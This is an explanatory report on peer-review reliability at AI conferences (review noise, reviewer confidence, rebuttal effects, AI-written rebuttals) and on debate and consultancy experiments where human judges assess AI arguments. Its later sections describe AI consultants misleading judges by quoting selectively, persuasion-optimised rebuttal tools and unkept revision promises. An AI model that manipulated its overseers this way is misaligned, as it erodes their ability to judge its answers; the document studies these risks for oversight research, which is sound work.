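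A flaw in the 2021 experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement. Authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and some put more work into answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, they replied only to the set with the higher average score.

Neither experiment could show which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They add that if mistakes are inevitable, varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because a consistent mistake excludes the same kind of paper every time. The argument is stronger for AI training, because training reinforces consistent mistakes.

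### Review noise at ICLR

Duplicate committees take a lot of extra work, and the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's workload. But most papers already have three or four reviews, and those ratings alone give some information about noise. At ICLR 2027, for example, 764 papers got the lowest rating from all three of their reviewers. If ratings had nothing to do with the paper, only about 247 would have. The surplus shows that reviewers of the same paper respond to something in common, and its size helps to show how strongly.

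Arbuzov and colleagues turn this idea into a model. Each paper has a quality s, scaled so that its variance across papers is 1. Each reviewer sees

x = s + e,

where e is an independent error with variance v, and the review form converts x into one of a few ratings. The variance v is the review noise, meaning the spread among reviews of one paper divided by the spread between papers. Two reviewers of the same paper share s but not e, so their readings have a covariance of 1 and each has a variance of 1 + v. The correlation between them is therefore

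r = 1/(1 + v).

Arbuzov and colleagues chose the value of v that best reproduces how often each combination of ratings occurs. They applied this method to the ratings reviewers gave before or early in the discussion with authors, then simulated a conference with each year's noise, number of reviews and rating scale. The simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average rating. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by s, the quality that all its reviewers' ratings reflect.

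| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Review noise | Correlation between two readings | Accepted papers that belong | Top-tenth papers that the conference rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

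Noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 (margin of error 2.52 to 2.99) to 4.21 in 2027 (4.00 to 4.40), a change well outside the margins of error. ICLR's switch from six rating levels to four in 2027 does not explain the rise, because when Arbuzov and colleagues merged levels in earlier years to imitate a coarser scale, their estimates moved by at most 0.18. The date when the ratings were copied matters more. In 2023, noise fell from 2.73 in the week the reviews came out to 2.22 about two weeks later. The 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion period. If discussion had already begun to reduce noise by then, the initial figure was above 4.21 and the real rise was larger.

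The ratings from 2023 to 2025, when the scale and form stayed the same, do not support the explanation that noise rose because overworked reviewers became careless. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05 squared rating points, while the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Noise is the first variance divided by the second, so it rose even though reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. The correlation between two recorded ratings fell from 0.24 to 0.19, but it would have risen to 0.26 if the variance between papers had stayed at 0.73.

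The papers' ratings became more similar mainly because high ratings became rarer. The share of 8s (a clear accept) fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share of low ratings hardly changed. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether more of the new submissions were mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. In either case, the fall in agreement does not show that reviewers were less careful. An AI developer could see the same pattern as its models improve, because when nearly all of a model's answers are good, judges will agree less about which is best, even if they judge as well as before.

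Most of the fall in simulated accuracy between 2026 and 2027 came from changes in procedure. The share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 points, and the extra noise accounts for only 0.7. The average number of reviews per paper dropped from 3.9 to 3.1, which lowered the share by 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the coarser scale lowered it by another 1.6 to 2.2. With three reviews on a four-level scale, 21% of the simulated papers tie exactly at the cutoff, and the simulation chooses between them at random. A finer rating takes a judge little extra time, so organisers who plan to average verdicts have reason to ask for more than a yes or no.

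These results are for a simplified conference that decides on early ratings alone. Real area chairs decide after reviewers have read the authors' replies and one another's opinions, and neither Arbuzov and colleagues nor Huang found a clear trend in the noise of final scores through 2025. But final scores can make a decision look more repeatable than it is. Huang fitted a similar model to final ICLR scores from 2021 and predicted that two committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of papers, while NeurIPS observed 26.6%. Discussion may have made reviewers on the same committee agree in ways that a second committee would not share. Inconsistency among area chairs may also explain the gap, since the prediction rose to 25.7% when Huang added randomness to their decisions.

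### What averaging buys

The correlation between two reviews also tells us how reliable an average of several would be. For k reviews with correlation r, the reliability of their average is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of k reviewers each. It resembles the formula for the effective number of judges, but r is now the correlation between reviewers' whole ratings instead of between judges' errors. A high r was bad in that formula but is good here, because the model counts everything reviewers share as quality.

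| Reviews per paper | Reliability at r = 0.27 (ICLR 2023) | Reliability at r = 0.19 (ICLR 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

At r = 0.19, going from three reviews to ten raises reliability by 0.29, but the next ten reviews add only 0.12. Reaching 0.90 would take 39 reviews. A project that collects three opinions on each AI answer and finds this much disagreement should treat the average as a rough signal. Twenty opinions would make the average much steadier but would not remove errors the judges share.

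The formula also works in reverse, which casts doubt on a well-known estimate from the 2014 experiment. Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and their personal opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, quality and personal opinion had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. They concluded that half the variation in scores was subjective, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between single reviews. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But if single reviews correlate at 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies only about 0.29 between single reviews.

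Huang did the same calculation for the 2021 committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.586, and got 0.26 assuming four reviewers per committee, or 0.32 assuming three. Reviewers on separate committees thus seem to agree about as weakly as ICLR 2023 reviewers did before discussion. The higher figure of 0.50 comes mostly from reviewers on the same committee, who may have influenced one another. To learn how reliable a panel is, organisers should therefore measure agreement before its members talk, or use a second panel.

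Spreading extra reviews evenly over every case improves decisions only slightly for the time it takes. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that giving each 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about fifty more working years of reviewers' time, and would raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. They propose that twenty people first rank short summaries of each paper that passed an automated check, and that only the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews. In a simulation that accepts a quarter of the papers, this design finds 76% of the best quarter, compared with 57% when every paper gets three full reviews, and it takes less time. The result assumes that someone who reads a summary judges about as well as someone who reads the whole paper, which nobody has tested. The assumption would be riskier in AI oversight, where the system under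 review may have written the summary.

### Confident reviewers agree more

Conferences ask reviewers how confident they are, but the scale combines certainty with expertise and effort. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, a 5 meant the reviewer was absolutely certain, knew the related work very well and had checked the details carefully. A 3 meant the reviewer was fairly confident but might have misunderstood something and had not checked the details.

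Confident reviewers agree with one another more. Arbuzov and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers who both reported confidence of 4 or 5 with pairs who both reported 3 or less. In 2023, noise was 2.7 for the confident pairs and 4.0 for the others. By 2025 it had risen to 3.9 and 5.1. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper pattern at ICLR 2023, where the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.24 at confidence 2 to 0.49 at confidence 5. Only 10% of reviewers reported a 5, so an organiser who relied on them alone would have no verdict on many papers.

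In 2023, confident reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more than those of less confident reviewers, with a variance of 2.34 squared points compared with 2.02. Confident reviewers still agreed better in relative terms because their ratings differed more between papers, with a between-paper variance of 0.86 compared with 0.50. They were more willing to separate papers they considered good from those they considered bad, and enough of them agreed on which were which to outweigh the extra variation in their ratings of each paper.

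When judges give scores with independent errors, the best weight for each score is one divided by its error variance, as Zahorodnii and colleagues show. On the 2023 figures, a confident review would then count about 1.5 times (4.0/2.7) as much as a less confident one, and on the 2025 figures 1.3 times as much. The table applies the 2023 figures to a panel of two confident and two less confident reviewers. It assumes that both kinds of reviewer respond to the same underlying quality and that the organisers have put their scores on a common scale.

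| Rule | Reliability of the panel's average |
|---|---|
| Use only the two confident reviewers | 0.43 |
| Count all four equally | 0.54 |
| Give confident reviewers 1.5 times the weight | 0.55 |
| Count all four equally and add a fifth, less confident reviewer | 0.59 |

Discarding the less confident reviews hurts far more than ideal weighting helps, and adding one more unsure reviewer helps more than either. A confidence threshold makes sense when new judges are easy to find and only confident verdicts will count, but with a fixed panel it discards information.

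A reviewer's record may be a better guide than their stated confidence. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested this at a neuroscience conference, CCN 2023, where each abstract had about nine reviews. They gave more weight to reviewers whose scores on other abstracts had been closer to the average of all reviewers. With these weights, the average of a few reviews came closer to the full group's average than a simple average did, with a mean squared error of 0.046 instead of 0.055. Weighting reviewers by how well their own submissions had scored made no difference. Both tests use the group's average as the right answer, so reviewers who agree with the majority count as accurate even when the majority is wrong.

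Confident reviewers may agree more because they know more, or because they share training and assumptions that lead them to the same mistakes. In Koriat's experiments with questions that most people got wrong, confident participants tended to agree on the wrong answer.

### Extreme scores, rejections and hedged language

Confident reviewers also give slightly more extreme scores. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, examined 4,332 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2019. They measured how far each score was from 5, which they treated as the middle of the scale, and found that this distance correlated with confidence at 0.15. Confidence thus accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how extreme the scores were, so an extreme rating gives organisers little evidence that the reviewer is certain.

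More confident reviewers are more decisive, and they lean toward rejection. Huang found that they gave slightly lower scores at ICLR between 2018 and 2022. In Arbuzov and colleagues' data for 2025, reviewers at confidence 4 gave one of the top two ratings 7.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for those at confidence 5. In *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) estimated that each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of acceptance by about 11%.

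When *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared only papers with average scores between 5 and 6, the difference nearly vanished, with reviewers' confidence averaging 3.58 for accepted papers and 3.61 for rejected ones. The two results are compatible if confident reviewers give lower scores but area chairs give their confidence little further weight. In either case, an organiser who keeps only confident reviews will also make the panel somewhat harsher. In AI oversight, it would be worth checking whether confident judges similarly favour accepting or rejecting answers before using confidence as a filter.

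Wu and colleagues also asked whether reviewers' language matched their stated confidence. They trained a model to find hedged sentences, which express doubt or caution, and applied it to reviews from ICLR and several conferences on language processing. Reviews averaged two hedged sentences at confidence 1 and five at confidence 5, but the more confident reviews were also much longer, at 27 sentences instead of 12. Hedged sentences therefore made up about 17% of the least confident reviews and 19% of the most confident ones.

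Wu and colleagues conclude that confidence scores match the review text well, partly because confident reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews. But the share of hedged sentences barely changes with confidence, so it is almost useless for checking a confidence score. The topics of those sentences are more informative. Reviewers at confidence 1 hedged most often about whether the paper was clear, while those at confidence 5 hedged more about whether its methods were sound. A reviewer can thus report low confidence because they did not understand the paper, or high confidence while having specific doubts about it. Asking judges separately whether they understood an argument and whether they believe it would distinguish confusion from doubt.

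### Confidence and later measures of quality

None of these findings shows whether confident reviewers are more often right. Testing this requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reviewers. The closest available test is Cortes and Lawrence's comparison of review scores from NeurIPS 2014 with each paper's citation count about seven years later. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate.

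| Average score from reviewers | Correlation with later citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 |

Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their quality scores did, though it explained only about 6% of the variation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the conference had accepted these papers largely on their quality scores. Most of the scores were therefore high, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the quality score did predict citations, with a correlation of 0.22.

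Papers whose reviewers felt confident later attracted more citations, but this correlation does not take their ratings into account, so it also does not show that confident verdicts were more accurate. A reviewer who was certain that a paper was poor would strengthen the correlation if the paper later became widely cited. A useful test for weighting verdicts would be whether confident reviewers' ratings predict citations better than unsure reviewers' ratings.

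A reviewer's confidence seems to depend partly on the paper. When two committees with different reviewers assessed the same papers in 2014, their average confidence scores had a correlation of 0.39. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and papers more likely to be cited. Wu and colleagues found doubts about clarity in the least confident reviews, which fits this explanation. An AI system can learn to write clearly whether or not it is right, so weighting judges' verdicts by confidence could reward fluent writing.

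Citation data suggest that authors' judgments of their own papers can be useful even when their stated confidence is badly wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that authors at NeurIPS 2021 typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, when only about a quarter got in. Yet *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that, in a large experiment at a leading AI conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Citations are an imperfect measure, since they reward popularity as well as quality. Though poorly calibrated, authors can tell their own papers apart, and asking them for a ranking uses that knowledge while preventing them from calling every paper excellent.

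## Conference records on how scores move after authors reply

Reviewers at ICLR can revise their ratings after the authors reply. Kargaran and colleagues followed about 73,000 ratings through this stage, and most did not change.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings recorded before and after | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Average rating, before and after | 4.86, 5.14 | 4.78, 5.15 |
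| Fall in the average gap between two reviewers of a paper | 10% | 9% |

The most common change was from 5, just below the acceptance threshold, to 6, just above it. Small changes near the threshold matter a great deal. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% by average rating dropped out of that group after the rebuttals. In 2025, ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same.

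Reviewers seem to revise their scores more often than they once did. About 10% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016 changed in score, and *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) suggested that the rebuttal stage might not be very useful. The figure was 13% at ACL 2018, a language-processing conference, according to earlier work surveyed in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023). It was 29.7% at EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference, according to *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026). The comparison is loose because the rating scales differ. Most of the EMNLP changes were only half a point, though about two thirds of those half-point changes crossed a boundary that could affect the decision.

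### Why upward movement does not settle the question

At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised about 17 ratings for every one they lowered. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a rebuttal only argues for the paper, so reviewers who honestly change their minds will mostly raise their scores. The imbalance therefore doesn't by itself show that authors wear their reviewers down.

This defence seems to conflict with probability theory. A reviewer who knows that authors always defend their work should treat a weak rebuttal as evidence against the paper. The reviewer's belief after the rebuttal should, on average, equal the belief before it, so downward revisions should balance upward ones.

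But a coarse rating scale can hide the downward revisions. Suppose a reviewer's honest opinion of a paper is 5, with a 25% chance that the authors can answer the main objection. A good answer would raise the reviewer's opinion to 6.5, and the lack of one would lower it to 4.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 5, as they should. But ICLR 2025 only allowed ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the reviewer would record 6.5 as a 6 and 4.5 as a 5. A quarter of such reviewers would raise their ratings, three quarters would leave them alone and nobody would lower one, which is close to what happened in 2025.

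The same pattern would appear if reviewers gave in to a quarter of authors regardless of what those authors wrote, or if a quarter of the papers improved during review. Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so we cannot use the records to calculate the correction and misleading rates, which would help to separate these explanations.

ICLR reviewers give a paper an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. When they raised the overall rating in 2025, 72% changed no other score and only 12% changed the soundness score. A reviewer who learned from the rebuttal that a method worked after all would have reason to raise both the overall rating and the soundness score. This is only slight evidence against correction, though, because many reviewers may not bother to update the other scores.

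### The pull of other reviewers' scores

Kargaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a sample of 4,000 papers to find out what predicts a change in score. They used a language model to label the strategies in each rebuttal. The best predictors were the reviewer's own initial rating and the average of the other reviewers' ratings. Low ratings were more likely to rise, especially when the other reviewers had rated the paper higher.

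The authors' replies had a weaker association with the outcome than the initial rating or the other reviewers' average. On a common scale, the coefficients for a rise were −1.01 for the initial rating and 0.55 for the other reviewers' average, compared with 0.23 for clarifications backed by evidence and −0.29 for vague defences. Unsupported agreement or disagreement had a coefficient of 0.19, nearly as high as that for evidence-backed clarifications. The estimates for these strategies also varied considerably between runs, so we can learn little from them about whether reviewers were responding to evidence in particular. Confident reviewers were somewhat less likely to raise their ratings and more likely to lower them, which could reflect either knowledge or stubbornness.

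Arbuzov and colleagues sorted the ratings by how far each was from the average of the other ratings for the same paper. The table covers ICLR 2025 papers that had at least three reviews and were not withdrawn.

| Initial rating compared with the other reviews | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 1 point below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 point above | 22% | 1.6% |
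| At least 2.5 points above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Ratings far below the rest rise ten times as often as ratings far above the rest fall. If reviewers were only learning from one another, the two rates should be about equal, so something else must be raising scores. It could be the authors' arguments, new results in the revised paper, or reluctance to block a paper that colleagues like.

These upward changes can matter for the decision. About three in ten papers had one review with a rating at least two points below every other. In 2025, reviewers raised that low rating about half the time. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers where they raised it and 19% of those where they did not. The records do not show whether the higher rating led to the acceptance or the reviewer raised it after seeing which way the decision was going.

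Reviewers can also change their scores before the authors have had much chance to argue. Kargaran and colleagues found that many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of ICLR releasing the reviews. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. Gao, Eger and colleagues found in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) that final scores at ACL 2018 depended largely on the reviewer's initial score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. Author responses had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers.

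Other tests have found less social influence. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether ICML reviewers follow whoever opens the discussion and found no evidence that they do. It also found that reviewers who joined the discussion had given lower initial scores than reviewers overall.

It can be sensible for reviewers to move their ratings toward their colleagues'. If four equally noisy reviewers rate a paper, the average of all four is a better guide than any one rating, so a reviewer who wants to be right should move most of the way toward it. But the organisers were going to average the ratings anyway, so they learn nothing new from such moves. If every reviewer moved toward the average, the average would stay the same, so this would do no harm. At ICLR, mainly the low ratings moved, which raises the averages of papers whose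 reviewers disagreed.

Raising the low outliers also accounts for most of the increase in agreement. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after rebuttal and discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues recalculated the correlation using final values only for ratings that had started at least 1.5 points below the other reviewers' average, and initial values for the rest. Updating these ratings, about 18% of all reviews, raised the correlation to 0.29.

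Disagreement fell most for papers that ICLR 2025 chose for talks, where the average gap between reviewers' scores shrank by 48%, compared with 6% for rejected papers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a conference is unlikely to choose a paper for a talk while a reviewer still wants to reject it.

### How much the exchange adds to prediction

Some reviewers may be ready to raise their scores before the authors reply. In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) removed the scores from ICLR reviews and had a language model guess them from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the model's guess was higher than the real score, compared with 8.3% when it was lower.

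A reviewer who writes a fairly favourable review but gives a low score may just need an occasion to raise the score to match the text. In that case, the rebuttal doesn't correct a mistake or overcome real opposition. But scores guessed from a review's text tend to fall closer to the average than real scores do, so the text will often seem too favourable for a low score. Part of the result may therefore repeat the finding that low scores rise more often.

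Louis and colleagues also asked how much the exchange with the authors adds to what the first reviews already predict. They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a prediction method gives a higher chance of a rise to a randomly chosen review whose score rose than to a randomly chosen one whose score did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

In 6,705 cases where reviewers engaged with the rebuttal, predictions based on the initial reviews had an AUC of 0.747. Adding information about the exchange raised it to 0.804. If you pair a case that had the predicted outcome with one that didn't, predictions from the initial reviews alone rank the two correctly in about 75 of 100 pairs, and adding the exchange raises that to about 80.

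Replies may still matter despite this small gain. Arbuzov and colleagues also quote the same work's finding that reviewers raised 2.7% of scores when authors did not reply and 27.0% when they did. Authors who expect rejection may not bother to reply, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. A rise can also be predictable from the initial review because the review contains a misunderstanding that the authors can easily correct.

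The features of the exchange most reliably associated with whether scores changed were mostly ways in which rebuttals fail, so reviewers seem to notice some bad replies. For AI oversight, we would also need to know how they respond to a reply that looks good but is false, and we cannot learn that from an association between poor replies and unchanged scores.

### Replaying the changes without the rebuttals

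Could reviewers come to agree more without learning anything new about the papers? Arbuzov and colleagues tested this in a simulation, which they call a replay. For 2025 it worked as follows:

1. They took 8,541 papers that had reached a decision and had at least three reviews with ratings from before and after the rebuttal. They used the initial ratings to estimate review noise.
2. They generated 40,000 artificial papers of known quality and gave them initial ratings with the same amount of noise.
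3. For each artificial rating, they picked a random real review that had started with the same rating and stood at a similar distance from its colleagues' average. They copied that review's final rating.
4. They ranked the artificial papers by average rating before and after these changes, and selected the top 32% each time.
5. They counted how many of the selected papers belonged in the top 32% by quality.

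The simulation ran twenty times for each year. The copied changes came from reviews of other papers, so they carried no new information about the artificial papers.

| | 2024 replay | 2024 actual | 2025 replay | 2025 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews, before and after | 0.17, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.15, 0.33 |
| Share of the selected list that changed | 19.1% | 23.3% | 21.1% | 26.1% |
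| Selected papers that belonged, before and after | 62.8%, 59.6% | Unknown | 61.3%, 57.7% | Unknown |

In both years the simulated reviewers agreed more and the selected list got worse. Two hypothetical papers show how this can happen. One gets ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 5, and the other gets 8, 6, 6 and 3, so both average 5.75. If each paper's lowest rating moves up to 6, the first paper's average rises to 6 and the second's to 6.5. The second paper moves ahead because its reviewers disagreed more, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

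The replay was almost certain to make the selection worse, because Arbuzov and colleagues found that the average initial rating selects papers nearly as well as the best estimate their model can make from the ratings. Changes that carry no new information can do little except disturb the ranking. The replay is more useful for measuring the size of that disturbance. In 2025, 32.5% of the papers that joined the list belonged there, compared with 49.5% of those they displaced. Real rebuttals would have to supply enough information to close this gap of about 17 points before they improved the selection overall.

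Real rebuttals can correct mistakes, and authors can improve their papers, but the replay leaves both out. It also changes each rating separately, whereas real reviewers of the same paper can respond to the same new evidence. This may be why the replay reproduced only about three fifths of the rise in agreement. Pressure on reviewers to reach a consensus could also explain the other two fifths, so we cannot treat that share as a measure of correction.

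A better test is to compare two committees that discuss the same paper separately. If discussion brings reviewers closer to the paper's real merits, the two committees' scores should also move closer to each other. At NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards.

This change is small by comparison with ICLR 2025. If the whole rise in agreement there had reflected merits that any panel would recognise, the correlation between the average scores of two separate four-person panels would have risen from 0.41 to 0.66. NeurIPS is a different conference, and some authors put uneven effort into their two sets of replies, which may have pushed the scores apart. Even so, the experiment gives little sign that discussion made the committees' judgments more repeatable.

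### A randomised test of whether reviewers move too little

Authors usually complain that reviewers are too stubborn. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial estimate when new information arrives. Liu and colleagues tested for it with 108 computer scientists who were PhD students or PhD holders with a recent publication.

All participants reviewed the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The control group saw an animated chart in which the tool's results improved from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw only the first frame, in which the results improved from 2.21 to 2.23. After the experimental group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores. Because the fault seemed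 to be technical, participants had no reason to penalise the authors for a mistake.

| Average score | Experimental group, before | Experimental group, after | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of results (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The revised scores ended up close to the control group's, even though only 28% of the experimental group changed their overall score. Reviewers may therefore respond properly to new evidence even at a conference where most scores stay the same.

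The experiment was too small to rule out anchoring in the overall scores. Liu and colleagues calculated the chance that a random member of the control group would give a higher score than a random member of the experimental group, counting ties as half. This was 59% before anyone had seen the correct chart and 50% after the correction, but the margin of error on the second figure ran from 40% to 61%, which includes the first. The result is clearer for the evaluation score, where the chance fell from 64% to 49% and the margin of 38% to 59% excludes the earlier figure.

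Unsure reviewers may have moved too little. Among participants with low stated confidence, the average revised score was 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unsure participants in the control group. Confident participants averaged 6.00 in both groups. Each group had only 13 unsure participants, so the difference justifies only a larger test. Still, it is a reason not to assume that unsure judges are the easiest to move.

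The experiment left out much of what might sway a real reviewer, including the authors' arguments and an audience of colleagues. Its design would still be useful for AI oversight, because a control group that gets all the evidence at once shows where judges should end up if its order makes no difference. But a misleading reply may fool the control group too, so organisers would also need cases with known answers.

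### When ICLR 2026 restored the first scores

The leak of reviewers' identities at ICLR 2026 forced the organisers to make decisions without revised scores. They learned of the security flaw on 27 November 2025, but people may have been exploiting it since 11 November, around the start of the discussion. The leaked data covered more than 10,000 papers. Some outsiders offered bribes, and one person posted reviewers' names on 600 papers.

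The organisers restored the original reviews and scores and stopped the discussion. They also assigned each paper a new area chair, so that people with the leaked data would not know whom to pressure. The new chairs read the original reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion up to that point. ICLR asked them to infer how the discussion would have ended if it had continued normally, and put them in groups of three so that they could consult each other on hard cases.

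ICLR later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The similarity suggests that the new chairs applied roughly the usual standard, but it cannot show that they chose the same papers as the normal process would have, or better ones. Some similarity was also likely because the chairs had been trying to predict the normal outcome.

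Under this arrangement, the reviewers gave their opinions, and someone else decided how much the authors' replies should count. Reviewers usually do both. The person weighing the replies had no earlier position to defend, but a misleading reply could still fool them. Nobody ran the two arrangements side by side, so we do not know which produces better decisions.

ICLR could undo the changes only because the earlier reviews still existed, and Lu recommends that conferences preserve and release as many versions of papers and scores as possible.

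### Rebuttals written by AI

Authors can now use AI to write their replies, which makes peer review more like AI oversight. In *Defend*, Khatri and Patwardhan (2026) found that language models did poorly on factual accuracy and on answering the specific criticism when asked to write a whole rebuttal directly. Working through the review one part at a time helped considerably, as did guidance from the author. This was in March 2026, and newer models may need less help.

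Some of these tools are openly designed to persuade. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes its goal as "strategic persuasion" and uses a model to score replies for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. The scoring model receives the review, the reply and the most relevant passage of the paper, and it cannot check whether a new experiment described in the reply took place. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) gives communication, which includes a respectful tone, the same weight as the quality of the argument.

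In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026), a language model plays the reviewer and decides whether to change its score. It is instructed to raise the score only if the authors give sufficient reasons, to expect small changes in most cases, and to consider whether the reply is consistent with the paper under review. This consistency check would catch a reply that contradicts the paper, but it could miss a false claim about something the paper never mentions.

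Promises to revise the paper are another weak point. *RebuttalAgent* counts them as part of constructiveness, so a promise can earn a higher score before anyone has kept it. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that rebuttals can promise revisions that authors never make. An AI system can write such promises with almost no effort, and a reviewer who raises a score because of one usually has to do so before seeing the final paper.

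No published experiment appears to have measured how AI-written rebuttals change human reviewers' scores. A high score from a model judge is a poor substitute, because it may depend on different things from a human reviewer's score. Testing whether AI-written replies correct reviewers or mislead them would require papers with known flaws and human reviewers who score each paper before and after reading the reply.

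## Experiments with one human judge and an AI's arguments

Unlike conference organisers, experimenters can choose questions with known answers and decide who argues for which side. In these experiments, one person at a time reads an AI system's arguments or questions it, and then gives a verdict. In some of them, a human stands in for the AI.

### Judges who could not read the text

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debates were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Skilled human debaters stood in for future AI systems, and in further sessions the language model GPT-4 argued instead.

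*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters only. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Every debate and consultancy lasted three rounds, and 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Michael and colleagues, human arguments | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4's arguments | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's arguments |
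|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| No arguments | Not measured | Not measured | 60% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. Khan and colleagues expect people who can read the whole story to get at least 89% right, so debate brought judges close to that level.

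Debate worked better than consultancy when humans or GPT-4 Turbo argued, but not when GPT-4 did, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

So an opponent seems to matter most when the consultant is good at misleading people. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as judges. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, the judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Training a system to win approval would select for persuasiveness much more strongly than picking the best of 16 arguments does.

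Most mistakes in consultancy happened partly because the judge never saw the decisive passage (52% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined). A consultant could quote passages that seemed to support a false answer and leave out the one that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant gave none, the judge couldn't tell whether it was being hidden or didn't exist.

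In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use the best evidence (46% and 67% of wrong verdicts). In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript.

Some judges also stopped too soon, before hearing arguments that might have changed their minds. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts in the 2023 experiment, the judge had decided after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after any switch.

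In both experiments, debaters could use verified quotations to prove what was in the story. Of the judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Without such proof, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Many questions in AI oversight have no text that settles them, and debate may work less well on those questions.

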